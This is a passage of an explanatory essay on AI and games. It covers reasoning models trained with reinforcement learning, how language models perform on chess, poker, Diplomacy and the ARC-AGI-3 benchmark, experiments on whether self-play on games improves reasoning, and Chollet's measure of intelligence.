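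OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that reinforcement learning had taught its o1 model to write out a long chain of reasoning, and that the model's accuracy rose with both more training and more time to think. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had increased both the training and the thinking time by another factor of ten for o3, a successor, and was still seeing gains.

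OpenAI didn't publish the training algorithm, so we can't tell from these descriptions whether the company borrowed anything specific from game programs. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail about its R1 models in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded a model when its final answer matched the known answer or its code passed tests. A version trained without worked examples of reasoning raised its score on the same exam from 15.6% to 71.0%.

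DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported that it did not work well for training. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and it was hard to train a network to judge a half-finished argument. The model instead learned to try an approach, identify a mistake and start again, all within one long text. At least in this best-documented case, reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward carried over from games, along with the general lesson that using more computation on a problem improves the result.

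The gains from thinking longer can also be modest. When Moalla and colleagues raised the spending limit for one Gemini model from $25 to $150 per problem, its total rose from 66 to 73 proofs out of 100.

### Problems without an exact check

In the interview with Manyika, Hassabis names three conditions for a suitable problem: a huge space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Apart from AlphaFold 2, the clearest successes meet the stricter condition that a computer can check each proposed answer with little computation, and usually exactly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that this approach to science therefore works only in fields that have reliable evaluators.

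Even an exact check covers only what someone has written down. In a public collection of formal conjectures, the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture was missing a hypothesis. Moalla and colleagues' program produced a short, correct disproof of that version, although mathematicians have known for two decades that the conjecture itself is true. Users of AlphaEvolve face a similar difficulty. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

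Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than proofs in Lean, because an expert has to read them. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI pointed out that reinforcement learning for language models relied heavily on problems with short answers, and that the models were much weaker at proofs. That July, Deep Think reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems, with proofs graded by the contest's own markers.

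Hassabis writes that Deep Think's approach was "inspired by AlphaGo", and in the interview he says that it translated the problems into a formal language and worked towards a verified proof. But according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the result, the model worked in natural language from start to finish, within the contest's time limit. Hassabis may have been thinking of AlphaProof, an earlier system, since his description fits it and the interview's footnote at that point cites the AlphaProof paper. The announcement mentions new reinforcement learning techniques but doesn't explain how the training rewarded a good written proof. Deep Think therefore shows that a model can succeed where the final answer has no automatic check, but it doesn't show that the model could have learned to do this without automatic checks in training.

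An agent built on Deep Think has since gone beyond contest problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the agent solved the main case of an Erdős problem from 1980, one of four that DeepMind reported solving autonomously in December 2025. A different system later turned the paper containing that result into 8,513 lines of verified Lean. The agent didn't need this exact check to find the result, though experts could still have judged the argument by reading it.

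There is less evidence from the sciences outside mathematics. Hassabis's main example is Google's AI co-scientist, in which language-model agents debate hypotheses. Given a question about antimicrobial resistance, it proposed the same explanation that a group at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer. The agreement is encouraging, but it is one case, and it was the group's experiments that made the hypothesis credible. A program that had to learn from such experiments would wait months or years for each result.

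## How well general-purpose language models play games

AlphaGo could play only Go, and Pluribus only poker. Developers train general-purpose language models, such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, on a broad range of text and other data for many uses rather than for one game. These models can attempt chess, poker or Diplomacy without retraining, because a few paragraphs of text can describe the rules and the position. Researchers have tested them on these games and on new ones whose rules are not explained to them.

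### Chess and poker

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where AI models play one another in public. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes the opening event, a chess knockout between eight general-purpose models. Each match lasted up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. Four games are too few to show which of two similar models is stronger. If two models were equally strong and never drew, one or the other would win the match within four games 62.5% of the time.

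Game Arena added Werewolf and two-player no-limit hold'em in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents them as tests of social skill and calculated risk. In Werewolf, a few players secretly act as werewolves and the rest try to identify them through conversation. Libratus and ReBeL played the same form of hold'em. Go is not among the platform's three games. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings that month. Google runs Game Arena and its own models came first, though this would matter more if people graded the games.

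First place in such a ranking means that a model beats other language models. It doesn't show how close the model comes to a specialised program, and in chess the gap is probably wide. Programs like Stockfish and AlphaZero search many thousands of positions per second. A language model without tools has to write out possible continuations as text, so it can examine very few, and it would need exceptionally good judgement to make up for this.

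Unlike Stockfish, language models can also output illegal moves. How much this hurts their results depends on the harness, the test software that controls a model's input, the information kept between turns and the actions it can take. A harness that lists the legal moves, as DeepMind's simulator did for MuZero, hides this weakness, while one that gives only the moves so far requires the model to keep track of the board.

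Ranking poker players reliably takes many hands. Without the correction for luck, the standard error over Pluribus's 10,000 hands against five professionals would have been about 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, more than its winning margin. A model could also rank first by winning money from weak opponents while being easy to exploit itself. Pluribus protected itself against exploitation by balancing its play across all the hands it might hold, and a language model that reasons only about its own two cards lacks this protection.

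### Diplomacy without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets any language model play Diplomacy, including the negotiations, without extra training. Earlier attempts had needed either the most capable models or special training, because the state of a game is complicated and takes a lot of text to describe. The team used data to improve the description step by step until a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish a match. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately.

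Cicero needed training on human games, a separate planner and filters to catch nonsense. An ordinary language model can now play Diplomacy without any of these, which shows breadth. But playing "adequately" is a much lower standard than placing in the top 10% of a human league, as Cicero did. The model also relies on a description of the board that Duffy and colleagues designed specifically for Diplomacy, so some of the game-specific engineering has moved from the program into the harness around it.

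### Games without instructions

Language models have probably been trained on the large literatures about chess, poker and Diplomacy. Testing how well a model handles something new therefore requires games that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a set of such games, called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

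The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes a novelty test in which the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

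Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are reserved for the foundation's competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those in which at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

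### How the scoring works

The score measures how quickly a player learns, counted in actions. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions, *h*, among the people who completed it. If a program needs *a* actions, its score for the level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. Thinking costs nothing, since only actions in the game count. Because of the square, a program that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also carry more weight. This example uses invented numbers for a game with five levels:

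| Level | Weight | Human actions | Program's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The program completed three of the five levels but scored 2.25 out of 15, or 15%. A program can therefore make a fair amount of progress on ARC-AGI-3 and still get a low score, but to score near 100% it must finish nearly every level about as efficiently as people do.

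### From 0.5% to 30% in four months

The best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a model could get Opus 4.6's score by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and scoring zero on everything else.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort.

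A jump this large could come from better general reasoning or from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, and considered targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible explanations for the larger gain. Anthropic had not explained that gain.

The foundation had already seen signs of such practice on its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which give a few solved examples of a grid puzzle and ask for the answer to another. The puzzles store colours as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The colours were correct, but the prompt didn't include the code, so the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. The designers therefore made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games deliberately different from the public ones. This makes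 memorising solutions useless, but practice on many home-made games of the same general kind might still help.

### What the harness may do

At release, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The models had no tools. Each reply carried over to the next turn, so a model could leave notes for itself.

The foundation chose this bare set-up after hiring researchers to build more helpful harnesses around three public games and testing those harnesses on the rest. A harness helped either greatly or not at all. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, while in another game it scored 0% with or without one. A harness that works on some games may therefore contain its builders' insight into those games. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every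 public game by replaying human solutions.

*ARC-AGI-3* also takes the 97.1% as evidence that leading models can read the grids well enough that perception does not hold them back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". Both could be right about different models, since models entered in the foundation's competition have to run offline on a single GPU, which rules out the largest ones.

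OpenAI had another objection to the bare set-up. Its models reason at length before each reply, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

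The Decoder reports that Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's set-up and 7.8% officially. The first score is nearly five times the second, not three times, so the two probably aren't directly comparable. Chollet accepted the main point. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

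In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both ways. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, along with the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

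| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

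Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also cost less, presumably because the model did not have to work the game out again on each turn. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. But the headline goes too far, because the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and can't solve them by itself. It lets the model remember its earlier thinking, as human players do. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different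 companies, but the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median covers successful players among ordinary members of the public, so the result doesn't make Astra superhuman under the definition used for AlphaGo and Pluribus, which requires a comparison with the best players. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

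In its notes, Astra recorded each game as objects, coordinates and rules in a compressed notation of its own, writing a sequence of moves as, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. *Schema* (2026) builds an agent around the same idea of modelling an unknown game as a program.

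Like MuZero, Astra learned how the game works and searched its own model of it. But MuZero needed at least 200 million frames of practice for each Atari game, while Astra needed fewer actions than a person. Much of the difference must come from what Astra had already learned about mazes, guards and programming before the game began, since MuZero started from random weights.

### Newer scores, and why the result is not general intelligence

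Other companies caught up within weeks. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are probably Provider Adapter scores, since the same list shows GPT-6 at 99.95%.

Not all capable models have this ability yet. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released the same month, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A recent DeepSeek model scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. Part of the gap may come from the harness, but a model can evidently do well on puzzles with worked examples and still be poor at working out a game's rules by playing it.

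ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. When it released the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Work outside games often has none of these properties. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which has no winning position.

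### The specialist and the generalist

A specialised program is still the natural choice for finding the strongest possible move in chess or Go. It is fast, needs little computing power, and almost no one can beat it in ordinary play. But it is built for a fixed board and rules, and its developers have to retrain it if either changes. A language model can start playing the altered game immediately, though its results elsewhere don't reliably predict how well it will play.

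The best language models of late 2026 can pick up a new game in minutes if it is small and deterministic and has a clear goal. People can do this too, and Marcus criticized AlphaZero and its relatives for being unable to. The language models' weights stay fixed during play, as AlphaGo's did, so what a model learns about a game is stored only in its notes and preserved reasoning. If the harness discards those, the model starts over on its next attempt.

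## Whether training on games improves other abilities

The language models in the previous section learned mostly from other material and then played games. Skill transfer in the opposite direction would mean that practicing games improves other abilities. Parents and teachers have long hoped that chess has this effect, and psychologists have tested whether it does in schoolchildren.

### Chess lessons and schoolwork

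In a 2016 meta-analysis, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. Children who took the lessons scored on average about 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive ability than children who did not. That would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

Most of the studies, however, compared chess lessons with no new activity. Having an enthusiastic instructor, or knowing they are in an experiment, can temporarily raise children's test scores whatever the activity. To rule this out, researchers use an active control group, which spends the same number of hours on a different new activity.

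Sala and Gobet ran two experiments in 2017 to test whether chess lessons improve mathematical problem-solving. In the first, with 233 pupils, one group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another played checkers and a third carried on as usual. In the second, with 52 pupils, Go replaced checkers. The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment. The second experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, but a trial in 100 English primary schools also showed no benefit in mathematics a year after the chess lessons. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues reviewed several kinds of cognitive training, including chess, music and video games. After allowing for placebo effects and publication bias, they estimated that the average effect on unrelated skills was about zero.

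### Earlier game-playing networks

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so it could not show any transfer between games. Researchers learned more by changing a game slightly after training. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious trained a network on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When they moved the paddle a little higher, the network played far worse.

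Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured this weakness in 2019 with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. They trained networks on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones. Even after training on 16,000 levels, their basic network did better on the levels it had seen than on new ones. Larger networks and standard remedies for overfitting narrowed the gap. New levels of the same game are a much easier test of transfer than arithmetic is.

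DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recordings, including the play of specialised programs. Using the same weights for every task, it reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. Gato therefore had the breadth that AlphaZero lacked, but there was less evidence that learning some tasks helped it learn others. DeepMind left some tasks out of the training and then gave the network a few examples of each. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks, but a network that started from random weights did better at the Atari game Boxing.

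### SPIRAL: three small games

A language model can write out its reasoning before each move in a game, much as it would for a mathematics problem, so habits learned in the game could carry over. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn poker has only three cards, and each player puts in one chip, gets one card and can bet one more chip. In the negotiation game, players trade goods that each of them values differently.

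The same model plays both sides, and a program determines the winner. As in AlphaGo's self-play, training makes the winner's output more likely and the loser's less likely. But the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average *b* of the results for each game and seat, and train on the difference between the result *R* and that average:

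*A* = *R* − *b*

If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the first player averages +0.3, subtracting each player's average makes a win count as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

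The team tested five models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 game records from a larger model. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
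| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The three large gains were all in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 1.4 points.

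Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games. There are only six ways to deal its cards, so the model can hardly have learned much mathematics from it. Liu and colleagues think it learned ways of reasoning instead. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for these in the game records and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer but don't establish it, because a model can also learn to divide a problem into cases from the mathematics in its original training text.

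A further experiment replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed, and training against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped less than self-play did. The team concludes that the gains come from facing an opponent that keeps improving, and that learning the rules and the answer format doesn't explain them. This is reasonable evidence, but Gemini was a hard opponent to learn from. At step 16 the model was winning none of its games against Gemini, and a player that always loses learns very little about which of its moves were better.

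### Tricks that only win games

A model can win at poker with the rule "King beats Queen", which is useless in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that SPIRAL rewards such rules just as much as reasoning that would work elsewhere, because it looks only at who won. Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning:

*A*′ = *A* × *φ* + 0.2 × *ψ*

Here *A* is SPIRAL's adjusted result. *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract, well structured and principled the reasoning is. *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. For example, a win with *A* = 0.7, *φ* = 0.5 and *ψ* = 0.75 counts as 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. A win counts as 0 if *φ* and *ψ* are both zero, as when the model wins by rules of thumb that never develop.

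Oddly, training with this formula discourages a careful analysis more strongly than a rule of thumb when both lose, because a low *φ* makes the penalty smaller when *A* is negative.

Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the eight benchmarks that both studies used, the average score rose from 33.1% to 37.5% with SPIRAL and to 43.3% with Stratagem. SPIRAL gained 4.4 points in this replication rather than 10.5, and Stratagem's score was slightly below the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues had reported for SPIRAL. Some of the differences also come from very few problems. Stratagem raised the score on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers out of 30.

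Five raters, who did not know which model had written each text, scored 50 samples per model for abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5. The base model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. SPIRAL's training on wins and losses alone evidently made the model's reasoning somewhat more abstract, so the objection is only partly right. Stratagem also uses a stronger model's assessment of good reasoning, which does not come from the games. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the same scoring would help as much on other material.

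### Games compared with other practice

The counterpart of an active control group is a model that gets the same amount of training on something other than games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *GAMESMITH*. They first had a language model write 26 new games, such as one in which completing a line loses and a card game won by the hand with the higher median card. To catch mistakes in the code, they had a second model write its own version of each game from the rules, and they rejected games whose two versions behaved differently.

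In the first stage of training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves (distillation). In the second stage, the smaller models improved by self-play. In the control condition, Qwen3-32B instead solved problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, and the smaller models imitated an equal amount of the resulting text. The scores are percentages averaged over 13 benchmarks.

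| Model | Before | Non-game problems | Three SPIRAL games | New and SPIRAL games | The same, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Distillation from the games raised the first model's score by 17.0 points, but distillation from the non-game problems raised it by 15.3, so only 1.7 points, a tenth of the gain, can be credited to the games. The same subtraction gives 3.1 points for the larger Qwen model, 3.3 for GLM and −5.8 for Mistral, for an average of about 0.6 across the four models. Each score comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

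Self-play added another 2.4 points to the first model. If all of that counts as an effect of the games, their share rises to 4.1 of the 19.4 points. This estimate is generous because the control model had no second stage, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might have helped it just as much. The gain also depended on a new way of calculating the average *b*, which combines recent results of the same game with a prediction based on its rules and size. With SPIRAL's method, self-play on the same games added only 0.2 points.

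Games compare better in mathematics, where distillation from games beat distillation from the non-game problems by 5.1 to 7.2 points on three of the four models, even though 43% of the non-game examples were mathematics problems. Li and colleagues say the games contain no mathematics, but they also note that some of the card and trading games require arithmetic. Their paper lists 40,042 non-game examples and 8,208 game examples for the same amount of text. If both counts describe the final training sets, the game examples were about five times as long, and the models may also have benefited from practice at sustained reasoning.

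Another control trained the models on the games without reasoning, so they learned to give only a move in the required format. The first model's score fell to 28.8%, far below its starting score, because it answered nearly every question immediately. This shows that written reasoning is essential, but the models may still have mainly learned to reason first and then answer in the right format. Testing that would require a control that keeps the reasoning but makes the problems trivial.

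### Drawing out what a model already knows

Training on games may therefore mostly bring out abilities that a base model already has but seldom uses. SPIRAL's own results give this explanation some support. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player choosing random moves. In Pig, a dice game, it won 0.2%. A copy trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6% of its Pig games, and so did an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so the copy had probably learned to give usable answers.

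Rulin Shao and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have known how to solve many of the problems. Random rewards did not work on Llama models, so results that rest mainly on Qwen may not hold for other models.

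Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained game-playing programs similar to MuZero on Connect Four and three other board games, then turned the programs' searches into written explanations of why one move was better than another. A teacher model given these explanations guided language models that were given only the board. In a control condition, the explanations came from a simple program that followed fixed rules without searching. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

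| Model | Before | Fixed-rule program | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

For the first model, the fixed-rule program produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained, so most of the benefit didn't depend on expert search. Qwen3-8B has a setting that makes it reason at length before answering. Turning this on raised its score by 26.6 points without any training, while training on games with the setting off raised it by 3.1. With the setting on, training on games didn't improve the model's mathematics, although its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 53.7% to 62.7%.

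In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 examples were enough for nearly the whole gain from distillation, which also fits this explanation. But with the number of examples held constant, going from four families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. If games served only as an occasion to write out reasoning, four families should have done almost as well. Variety might still help by preventing habits that suit only one game, so this result doesn't prove that the games taught new ways of reasoning.

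### How to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train copies of the same models on different material, with the same amount of text, example length, teacher and amount of reinforcement learning. One group would play games. Another would play the same games with the winner picked at random. The others would work on non-game problems with checkable answers, or on long but trivial exercises such as sorting lists step by step. Some of the models should already be good at reasoning, and each run should be repeated several times to show how much the scores vary by chance.

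If models improved as much from games with randomly chosen winners or from trivial exercises as from real games, the games would only be drawing out abilities the models already had. Models would be learning something new from real games if those games helped more than every other condition, including in models that already reason well.

Studies of training on games should also give the trained and untrained models many attempts at each test problem. Suppose an untrained model solves a problem 5% of the time. In 64 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once. Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes the model much more useful, but the ability was already there. If the trained model solved problems that the untrained one never did, that would be better evidence of a new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 for reinforcement learning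 on mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. *SPADE* (2026), by a team that includes several of SPIRAL's creators, extends self-play to a model with 30 billion. The model writes new environments as programs and learns by acting in them. In games, this beat training on a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across three models. The result suggests that the approach still works at that size. But the experiment compares two ways of supplying environments, so it doesn't show whether games are better than other practice.

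None of the experiments used a frontier model. Such models have already had extensive training in reasoning, so the closest comparisons are the small models that already reasoned at length before training on games. Those gained 1.4 points in SPIRAL and 0.1 in Molfetta and colleagues' study. Training on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker would therefore probably add little to a frontier model's reasoning. Harder games, such as Diplomacy, might still improve it.

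## The dispute over whether skill at games is evidence of intelligence

People who play excellent chess or Go are usually good at learning other things too, so observers reasonably take their play as a sign of intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether a program's skill is also a sign of intelligence. Some point out that programs get their skill from far more practice, or far more task-specific knowledge, than any person has. Others are struck by how simple the learning method can be, and expect such methods to produce intelligence when used in environments richer than a board game.

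### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why skill at a game like chess is evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that would also work on other subjects. A program can play well without that ability if its developers build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply huge amounts of training data. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and argues that neither method necessarily makes a program better at handling anything new.

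This is also his answer to an old complaint in AI, that once a program succeeds at a task, critics decide the task never required intelligence. In his view, the task did require intelligence, but it was that of the researchers who worked out how to build the program.

His extreme example is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, even though it can only match similar cases.

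AlphaZero does much more than look up positions it has seen. Its 21 million training games of Go contained perhaps four billion positions, a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁷⁰ possible, so it must generalise a great deal to play well. Chollet would call this local generalisation, the ability to cope with new cases of a familiar kind. He contrasts it with the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that even local generalisation can have large gaps.

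Chollet uses OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, as an example. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet also wrote in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof have since made that claim outdated, but his main argument, about what a high level of skill proves, doesn't depend on it.

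### The definition, applied to Go

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how much the tasks require it to generalise. For a single task, the core of his formula is

*θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

Here *θ* is the level of skill the system has to reach. To find the other quantities, take the shortest computer program that can do the task at that level:

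- *P*, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information in the training data, as a share of the same total. If a slow learner needs information repeated, the repetitions count too.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing after combining the system's initial contents with the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

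The full formula averages over many tasks, weights each by how much we value it, and gives less credit to a system that reaches the required level only some of the time. This example uses invented numbers, with *θ* = 1:

| System | *GD* | *P* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| System with most of the solution built in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

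All three end up equally skilled. Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways, because it increases *P* and leaves less for the system to work out.

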